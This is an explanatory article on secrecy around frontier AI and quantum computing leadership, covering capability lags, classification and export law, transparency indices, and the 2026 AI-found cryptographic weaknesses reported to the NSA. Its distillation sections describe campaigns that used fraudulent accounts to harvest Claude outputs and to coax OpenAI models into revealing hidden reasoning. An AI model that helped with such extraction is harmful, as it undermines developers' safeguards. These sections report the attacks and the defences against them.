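# Secrecy about who leads in frontier AI and quantum computing

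## What does it mean to lead in AI or quantum computing, and who may know?

A few companies and states are competing to lead in artificial intelligence and quantum computing, and they keep much of what they have achieved secret. In AI, a model is the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant, and the competition centres on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Quantum computing is the attempt to build computers that use the physics of single atoms and very small circuits to solve certain problems that would take ordinary computers far too long.

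Frontier AI and quantum computing have little in common technically, but each could give its leader access to other people's encrypted communications, and therefore a military advantage. In both fields, the public record may also lag behind the real state of the art. In a joint announcement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two of the leading American AI companies, disclosed that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies declined to say how or exactly when they found them, and urged everyone to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

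### Kinds of lead

To lead is to have reached some level before anyone else, so a lead is naturally measured in time. The capability lag between two developers or countries is the time between one reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. The difficulty is defining what the level refers to, since people who call a country "ahead in AI" may mean at least five different things.

Leadership in AI is easiest to check by comparing released models, since anyone can buy or download them and run tests. American companies lead on this measure, by a margin that observers usually put in months. But developers may also have unreleased models, which they have trained and may use internally but have not offered to the public. A company or country whose best public model is second-best could therefore have the best model in the world. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety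 debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, cautioned that it is "quite possible" that Chinese developers privately hold very good models, though he pointed to no particular one.

Computing power means the specialised chips on which companies train and run their models. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put American capacity at roughly seven times China's in November 2026. Two weeks earlier, Parrack (2026) had put it at about nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The difference is probably due to the difficulty of counting chips. Where the chips are also doesn't fully show who uses them, because Chinese laboratories get some of their computing power overseas. Parrack argues that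 this lead matters more than a few months' advantage in research because, as AI gets better at doing research, more chips allow more AI researchers and experiments to run at once. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, an objection Parrack addresses.

A lead in research ideas is harder to see. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories, short of chips, have worked to get more out of each one. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to cut the computation and memory that a model uses to relate the parts of a long text to one another. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, then adopted the approach, so DeepSeek had it to itself only briefly. Chan adds that American companies now share fewer of their cutting-edge findings than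 before. If so, outsiders see Chinese ideas more clearly than American ones, and a comparison of published papers will overstate China's relative position.

A country can also lead in adoption, meaning how far its economy or army actually uses AI. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, and that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through industry than about building the most general system.

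These measures can favour different countries, as an example by Polyakova, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in the summer of 2026, shows. Capability and capital favour the United States, cost and industrial capacity favour China, and battlefield adoption favours Ukraine, where no company trains a frontier model. Ukrainian drones use AI to steer through Russian jamming, which Polyakova credits with raising strike success "from as low as 20% to as high as 80%". Those figures compare a worst case with a best case, so the typical gain is presumably smaller, but the measures would still favour different countries.

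### The contenders in late 2026

The leading American AI companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the others want. In China, the main developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), and Huawei is the main domestic chip supplier. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral, which Polyakova places in the middle tier.

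Quantum computing has more contenders, partly because nobody knows which hardware will win. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, a blog post from about the end of 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that two approaches had the year's most impressive demonstrations. One holds charged atoms in a trap (Quantinuum, Oxford Ionics) and the other uses superconducting circuits (Google, IBM). He adds, with a "perhaps", machines built from neutral atoms (QuEra, Infleqtion, Atom Computing). *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Quantinuum was pairing its quantum processors with conventional chips in data centres.

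China's best-known quantum computers are the superconducting Zuchongzhi series and the light-based Jiuzhang 4. Professors at the University of Science and Technology of China lead both projects. In *全球量子计算研究进入关键跨越期*, a survey for the state news agency Xinhua, 张 and 沈 (2026) quote Zhu Xiaobo, who leads work on Zuchongzhi, as saying that Chinese researchers support open global sharing of knowledge in the field. He was speaking to a state outlet about academic science, and his statement does not show what the Chinese military may have. The survey also reports that Google aims to have a quantum computer able to do valuable industrial work by the end of 2029.

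Governments fund much of this work and also compete with each other. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the European Commission announced plans for up to 50 billion euros in combined funding for quantum computing and AI, to avoid losing ground to the United States and China. The two US bodies that matter most for secrecy are the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

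### Quantum computers and encryption

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, with a number called an amplitude for each value. Describing *n* qubits together can take 2ⁿ amplitudes, but reading out the qubits yields only one result, at random, so it is misleading to say, as popular accounts do, that the machine tries every answer at once. Quantum algorithms use the fact that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so different routes to the same result can cancel out. They arrange their operations so that wrong answers mostly cancel and right ones reinforce each other.

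Researchers know how to do this for only some problems. According to Aaronson, the main ones are simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of today's cryptography and, eventually, making modest gains in areas such as optimisation.

The cryptography at risk is public-key encryption, which lets two parties who have never met set up a secret key over an open line. Banks, browsers and messaging services all depend on it. Its security relies on arithmetic that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The RSA system, for instance, would fail if someone could quickly find the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that does this by turning the search for factors into a search for a repeating pattern.

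To factor 15, for example, one takes successive powers of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length four. Half of four is two, so the next step uses 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, which gives the factors of 15. For the numbers of some 600 digits that protect real traffic, the pattern is far too long for any known method to find on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can find its length through cancellation among the amplitudes.

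All of this assumes error-free qubits. Physical qubits, each a single quantum unit such as an ion or a superconducting circuit, are prone to errors. Aaronson reports that several kinds of hardware now carry out operations on pairs of qubits with more than 99.9% fidelity, or less than about one error per thousand operations. Breaking a real key takes billions of operations, so a machine with that error rate would make an error almost immediately.

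The remedy is the logical qubit, an error-corrected qubit built from many physical ones. The physical qubits together store one qubit of information, and the machine repeatedly checks them against one another, which exposes errors without reading that information. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, and less reliable if it is above. A company's count of physical qubits is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption now in use. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine.

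Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It runs on ordinary hardware and replaces factoring with mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. The US standards institute, NIST, issued its first full set of standards in 2024. One reason to switch before a quantum computer can break current encryption is that an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later.

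A scheme designed to withstand quantum computers is not guaranteed to be secure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used one of the company's models to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The work affected no production systems, and HAWK is not one of the NIST standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say their later findings do not affect those standards.

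### Need-to-know, classification and trade secrets

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), American officials classify information as Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave" damage. Even someone cleared for a given level may see restricted information only if a task requires it, a rule called need-to-know. The order makes this a condition of access in addition to an official finding that the person is eligible and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

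A Top Secret clearance for work on satellites does not entitle an engineer to see a Top Secret assessment of China's quantum programme. Under a federal regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of the US code of regulations, nobody, including a general, has a right to classified information because of rank, and the person who holds the information decides whether someone else's duties require it. "The government knows" can therefore mean that a few dozen people know, and officials writing AI policy may not be among them.

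A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable steps to protect and that has value because competitors lack it. The law punishes theft of a trade secret but offers no remedy against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. Companies keep trade secrets to hold competitors back, but the White House order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's discovery does not become classified under it merely by being dangerous, though other laws go further.

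Ordinary publication delay is a milder form of secrecy. Researchers hold a result back while they check it, file a patent or give others time to repair a flaw, but they intend to publish it eventually. The December announcement is hard to place on this scale. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings so that defenders have time to act, which resembles a delay, but they have set no date for publication. They are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries. Publishing the methods would help attackers directly, while publishing the dates would mostly help rivals work out how good a model has to be to find such weaknesses and how long ago the two companies had one.

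### Three frontiers

With this much held back, the "state of the art" can mean what is published, what a company knows internally, or what a government holds as classified. All three appear in the cryptography case. The HAWK attack was public from July. Until Anthropic and OpenAI announced other weaknesses in December, those were known inside the companies and to the officials they had told. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, began privately telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, and that "the secret held for months". It also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, but the NSA has pushed back on such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

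Outsiders can say least about the classified frontier. VandeHei notes that some of the best tools at the NSA's headquarters have long been highly classified, and no outsider can tell whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. Its reported alarm is equally consistent with the companies having overtaken it and with the agency having known for years and not wanting China to find out or to steal the companies' work.

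There is no fixed order among the three. In general AI capability, the companies are probably ahead of any government, since they own the chips and employ the researchers, and VandeHei describes the NSA examining their unreleased models rather than building rivals to them. Their lead is less certain in code-breaking, where agencies have decades of unpublished work behind them. Information also crosses the boundaries between the three. The bank JPMorganChase tested Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and then published *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a study of the US-China competition. According to a note in the study, it relies entirely on open sources and leaves out anything non-public the bank learned from the testing, so its readers know less than the bank does.

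In quantum computing, the worry about secrecy covers calculations as much as machines. A resource estimate calculates how many qubits and operations a quantum computer would need for a task. Researchers have so far published such estimates for breaking real encryption, but Aaronson warns that at some point they will stop, and may have stopped already. There is a precedent in nuclear physics. In February 1939, Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained uranium fission in the journal *Nature*. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and sent the result only through military channels.

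A commenter under Aaronson's post objected that any organisation able to build such a quantum computer could work out the figures for itself. That seems right for a builder close to finishing, but less convincing for a government that has yet to decide whether to start. The 1940 memorandum was important to just such a decision, because its estimate of the uranium needed was low enough to make a bomb look worth attempting.

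## Why do companies hide how far they have got?

Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate out of the journals because Germany might build a bomb first. AI companies have more varied reasons for secrecy, and what they hide depends on the reason. A company worried about rivals hides its methods, while one worried about misuse may describe a model in detail but let almost nobody use it.

### Keeping methods from rivals

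When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 used the standard design for language models, was trained on public and licensed text, and was then refined using human feedback. The report gives no further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power or data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

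A graph in the GPT-4 Technical Report shows how a company can demonstrate an ability while hiding the computing power behind it. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, before training it. Its researchers trained small models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted their losses to the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is computing power and c is the loss that would remain however much of it they used. The fitted curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the graph gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. This choice of unit changes the constant *a* but not the shape of the curve, so readers can see that the method works without learning how much computing power any of the models used.

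Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4. That is plausible, since knowing a model's size helps a rival estimate the cost of matching it but is of little use to a criminal. OpenAI withheld even rough figures. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an assessment of GPT-4's transparency, would have accepted the amount of training data to one significant figure, but gave the company a zero on that item.

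### Theft and copying

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion, so stealing one could be far cheaper than building one. It adds that thieves who want to reach the frontier, rather than follow it, must take a model before its release. A company that announces a strong unreleased model therefore tells thieves that it has one worth stealing.

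The incidents that Delaney and Acharya describe are less serious than the theft of a model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI. Secrecy about a model is a poor substitute for good security, and companies' security may be modest. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from one that stops hobbyists to one that withstands the most capable states. Google has described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second-lowest level.

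Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

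Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls on their chips, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, so it is doubtful that copying Claude explains much of DeepSeek's progress, although a small number of well-chosen exchanges can be valuable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities, alongside chip smuggling and the remote use of foreign hardware.

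Distillation gives companies a particular reason to hide how their models reason. Current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and that working can teach another model more than the answer alone. OpenAI keeps the exact text from users. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reported that outsiders had been trying since at least early July to make its models reproduce the hidden text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published two months later, described protecting this text as a matter of cyber safety too. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users and independent researchers from examining it.

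### Misuse, public alarm and timing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published the following month, access to the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, and Anthropic could do this while widely publicising the model's abilities. The cryptographic weaknesses of December are a harder case because describing them could help an attacker.

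Fear of regulation or public alarm is harder to document, since a company that hides something for this reason is unlikely to say so. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI may be an example. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees about it but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to be a private individual. That explanation may be sincere, but the decision meant lawmakers spent a year debating AI security without knowing about the breach.

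Delaney and Acharya compare AI with nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, regulation became so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. An AI company could conclude from this history that it should keep its accidents quiet. Delaney and Acharya instead conclude that the industry should accept some oversight early, before an accident leads to stricter regulation.

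Companies often keep a product secret because it isn't ready. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all go through months of testing before release. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company had already announced that result, so it got the publicity long before customers or rivals could examine the model.

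A company may also keep a model to itself if the model speeds up AI research, because selling access would give competitors the same help. Delaney and Acharya expect this motive to strengthen as models do more of the research, and it may explain some of the late-2026 reports of powerful unreleased models. Chinese companies seem to face similar pressures. Anthropic observes that they have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If this continues, their progress will be harder to follow.

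### Secrecy inside the laboratory

A company that wants to keep a method from rivals usually has to keep it from many of its own employees too, because people change jobs. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues whom the company had admitted to the project. Code names let staff refer to a project in calendars and requests for chips without revealing what it is.

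Access to models can also depend on where someone works. Google's engineers, for example, have used a coding assistant called Gemini for Google, which the company trained on its private data and does not offer to outsiders. Delaney and Acharya warn that the stricter step of cutting a laboratory's networks off from the internet could slow its work and put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

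Confidentiality agreements also bind employees after they leave. They protect trade secrets, but companies can draft them to cover much more. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Such an agreement could keep a former employee from warning the public about a model's dangers, even if the warning would reveal nothing useful to a competitor. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report.

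### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic record of what AI companies make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, they gathered the public information themselves.

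The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Part of the decline occurred because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that was still one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

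Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and four other companies no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, although anyone can download their models. Users can't learn from the weights what data or how much computing power went into them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

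Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes these differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to incentives across the industry. Incentives probably matter more than this suggests. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into their models. IBM, one of the four, is not competing to build the most capable model, so it gives away little by explaining how it built its own. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

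The index assesses companies' flagship models, so a company could score well without disclosing a better one that it had not released. The index is also a year old. More recently, Ritchie (2026) reported in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that no company had published the computing power used to train any of the leading models. The research group Epoch AI makes estimates, but they can be wrong by a factor of 30, and nearly all the leading models of the past year have no estimate.

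Ritchie wants the figures because they would help show whether progress comes from more chips or better methods. If it comes mainly from chips, it can go only as fast as factories and power supplies are built. Better methods could spread much faster. Companies already have the figures, since regulators require them, and Ritchie argues that they could publish them the same day. But companies have a commercial reason to withhold them, because if a leading model had needed surprisingly little computing power, rivals would learn that a more efficient method existed and was worth looking for.

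### Advertising a lead

Companies also benefit from being seen to lead. A reputation for having the best model attracts customers and investment, and it helps with hiring because many researchers want to work where the most advanced models are. A company may therefore hide its methods but publicise its results. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size but published its results on more than thirty exams, including a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. It also published a weak result, a competitive programming rating below the fifth percentile. But OpenAI chose the exams, and readers could not tell how much computing power the results had taken.

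Governments are another audience. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic told policymakers that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This argument works only if the lead is valuable and easy to lose. An estimate of several months supports it, because a lead of several years would make new controls seem unnecessary. Anthropic acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain, and its concern about authoritarian governments may be sincere. But it would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check its estimate against independent tests.

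Securities law limits how selective a company can be about what it discloses. In the United States, companies that offer shares to the public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face penalties for misleading statements. They must report their revenue, profits or losses, and major spending commitments, even when the figures are bad.

These figures are much more reliable than a press release, but they describe the business rather than its models. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, so nobody can work out from total spending how much computing power a particular model used. A spending commitment also doesn't show how capable a company's unreleased models are.

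### Quantum roadmaps and investors

Quantum companies rely even more on promises, because their machines do not yet do much that customers need. Many publish roadmaps, or dated plans for larger and more reliable computers. Aaronson writes that the hardware results of 2025 led him to take the roadmaps of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. He sees almost no overlap between companies that are trying to solve the real technical problems and companies that have "optimized for doing IPOs", meaning first sales of shares to the public.

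Aaronson's main target in *Quantum Investment Bros* is IonQ, which builds quantum computers from trapped ions and had a stock-market value of about $17 billion when he wrote. He accuses the company of promoting quantum computers for tasks such as recognising handwriting, where he sees virtually no basis for expecting an advantage. He also says that it sells machines to governments that don't understand what the machines are for, and that its hardware has lagged well behind Quantinuum's. However, IonQ had recently bought Oxford Ionics, whose demonstrations Aaronson ranks among the year's most impressive, so one can't judge all of IonQ's technology by its marketing.

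Aaronson also objects to IonQ's assurance to Congress that quantum computers, unlike AI, don't "hallucinate" because they are deterministic. This is wrong as a general description, because reading out qubits gives a random result. One commenter partly defended the claim by saying that a quantum computer that factors 15 will always arrive at 3 and 5. That is true of the final answer once someone has checked it, but individual runs can fail, and the defence doesn't cover tasks whose answers are hard to check.

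Aaronson reports that an investor in IonQ replied by promising to post about him every day until his university fired him. The investor also suggested that Aaronson was profiting from his criticism, perhaps by betting against the shares, which Aaronson denies. The attack did not address his technical points.

Investors had earlier used Aaronson's words for the opposite purpose. He had called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, and later explained that factoring 15 would count. An enthusiast on Twitter presented the original remark as support for IonQ's roadmap, which Aaronson had not mentioned.

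Most investors have little chance of checking such claims themselves. Another commenter on his blog wrote that even specialists with access to gossip and confidential information almost never bet for or against quantum companies. Perhaps they can't tell who will succeed, but some may abstain because trading on confidential information can be illegal.

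## How do governments restrict information about the lead?

A company can release its staff from a confidentiality agreement at any time, as OpenAI did in 2024. Government restrictions are harder to escape, because some bind people who never agreed to them, and breaking them can lead to prison. Four US restrictions matter for AI and quantum computing. They were developed for weapons, government contracts, patents and trade, and they are poorly suited to privately funded AI laboratories.

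### Classification and nuclear data

The White House's classification order allows information to be classified only if the government owns or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, which include cryptology and scientific matters related to national security. The official who classifies it must be able to describe the damage disclosure would cause. The official then sets an end date, usually within 10 years and at most 25 years away, with exceptions for the most sensitive material.

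The ownership condition excludes most private AI research from classification. If Anthropic reports a weakness in an encryption method to the NSA, the agency can classify its own assessment, but doing so does not make the company's discovery government information.

Companies come under the order mainly by agreement. A laboratory that takes a classified contract accepts the government's rules for that work. An employee who gets a clearance to learn what the government knows signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. The agreement doesn't cover what the employee already knew, but after months of joint meetings it could be hard to tell who contributed which part of an idea, so a cautious employee would presumably say nothing about it.

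Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the materials that fuel them, and using those materials to generate energy is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has released it. No official has to decide to classify it, and the rule applies whether a weapons laboratory or a student at home worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

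In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally use the act to silence someone who never had access to classified information.

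The act covers AI research only when it involves nuclear matters. If a model produced an unpublished detail of nuclear bomb design, that detail would arguably be born secret. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI or cryptography, so people can publish their mathematical discoveries unless another law applies.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, staff at the US Patent Office pick out patent applications that might affect national security and show them to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency considers it necessary. Inventors who publish anyway can lose their right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. Those who comply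 can claim compensation.

About 5,800 patent secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2018, about 5,900 in 2020 and just over 6,000 in 2022, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. The office receives several hundred thousand applications a year, so few inventors receive an order. Many of the orders cover work the government paid for.

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the US government responded with a secrecy order. The university protested, and the government lifted the order within months.

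The Patent Office can examine an invention only if the company files a patent application. AI companies usually protect their training methods as trade secrets, so most of that work falls outside the act. Quantum companies are more exposed to the act because they build physical devices, which gives them more reason to seek patents.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Export controls reach further into private research, because they can apply to what one colleague tells another. The Commerce Department lists goods, software and technology that may need a licence before they leave the country. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, such as an unpublished design. When someone in the United States gives that information to a foreign national, the rules treat it as an export (a "deemed export") to the person's country of citizenship or permanent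 residence.

In September 2024 the department added quantum computers to the list, along with some of the cooling systems and electronics they depend on and the technology for making them. The rule covers machines with as few as 34 working physical qubits if their error rate is very low, and any machine with 2,000 or more, whatever the error rate. If an engineer in the United States explains an unpublished method of building such a machine to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats that as exporting the method to China.

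American quantum laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and a strict version of the rule could have forced many of them out. The department therefore issued a general licence that lets companies share the newly listed quantum technology with foreign staff without applying for permission each time, though they must report sharing it with nationals of certain countries, including China.

The rules exempt published information and "fundamental research", which is research whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict. A university physicist can usually discuss such work freely with foreign students. A company that keeps the same result as a trade secret can't rely on the exemption, so the result is subject to government control.

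For AI, the department has mainly restricted chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Tools designed to defeat encryption have been on the list for much longer, and the controls also cover some of the unpublished know-how behind them. Export controls are therefore the most likely of the four American instruments to cover an AI laboratory's code-breaking research, at least if the laboratory employs foreigners.

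### China's rules for researchers

Chinese law restricts where researchers go as well as what they share. Under the State Secrets Law, which China's legislature revised in 2024, information about science and technology can be a state secret. The law has three levels of secrecy, with standard maximum terms of 10, 20 and 30 years. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad. After leaving such a job, they enter a "declassification period" that limits foreign travel and new employment. The revision also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if disclosed.

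China has its own version of the deemed export. The Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item, including technical data, to a foreign person or organisation. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export the government bans or restricts, including quantum cryptography. In August 2020, the government added systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. At the time, the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. The change meant ByteDance would probably need Beijing's approval to include the app's recommendation algorithm in a sale.

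For AI researchers at private companies, the restrictions seem to be less formal. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither practice appears in a published regulation, so outsiders can't tell how many people are affected. DeepSeek kept publishing model weights and papers about its methods, so the aim can't have been to keep everything secret.

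Quantum research in China is closer to the state. Alibaba gave its quantum laboratory's equipment to Zhejiang University in 2023, and Baidu soon announced a similar donation to a research institute in Beijing. These donations moved more of the field into public institutions, where officials can apply secrecy rules more directly. This is one reason to be cautious about comparing Chinese and American machines.

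### The encryption findings of 2026

None of the four American instruments clearly explains how the government handled the encryption findings of 2026. It seems to have relied mostly on requests.

The private reports to the NSA and CAISI came first. VandeHei, who names no sources, dates them to the summer. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed that they "promptly" told the government about the weaknesses they found, but they have not said which agencies they told or when.

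Only unnamed sources have described the next step, a request to pause the research, which The New York Times reported on 3 December. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds Google to the list. Its two sources said that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic had been holding off since October. If that is right, Anthropic stopped at least a month before the public heard of any problem. VandeHei considers it unclear whether every company complied.

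On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The company could have finished the work before October, so its publication doesn't rule out a pause. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) explains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the papers are separate from the secret findings. Outside cryptographers found the papers interesting and saw no threat to any cryptography in use.

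In a public joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

The NSA sent a second, starker message that day to the people who run the government's classified and military networks. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes it as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. The two messages are compatible, because an attack that nobody can yet carry out widely may still worry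 an agency whose information must stay secret for decades.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, endorsed the official guidance the same day. British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and saw no immediate threat. The evidence that the findings exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the pause.

The official statements did not identify which methods the discoveries affected. On 3 December, NIST added a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring older ones. According to Soghoian, this statement did not seem to address the secret findings. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and, if they speak, risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. Other specialists tried to work out which methods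 were affected from those the NSA had told its own operators to remove, so the guidance revealed something about the secret findings.

The gap in information caused harm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. Soghoian worries that a hurried migration could knock out important systems, and compares it unfavourably with the years programmers spent planning and testing fixes to how computers stored dates before 2000. It is hard to know whether a fuller announcement would have caused less panic or more.

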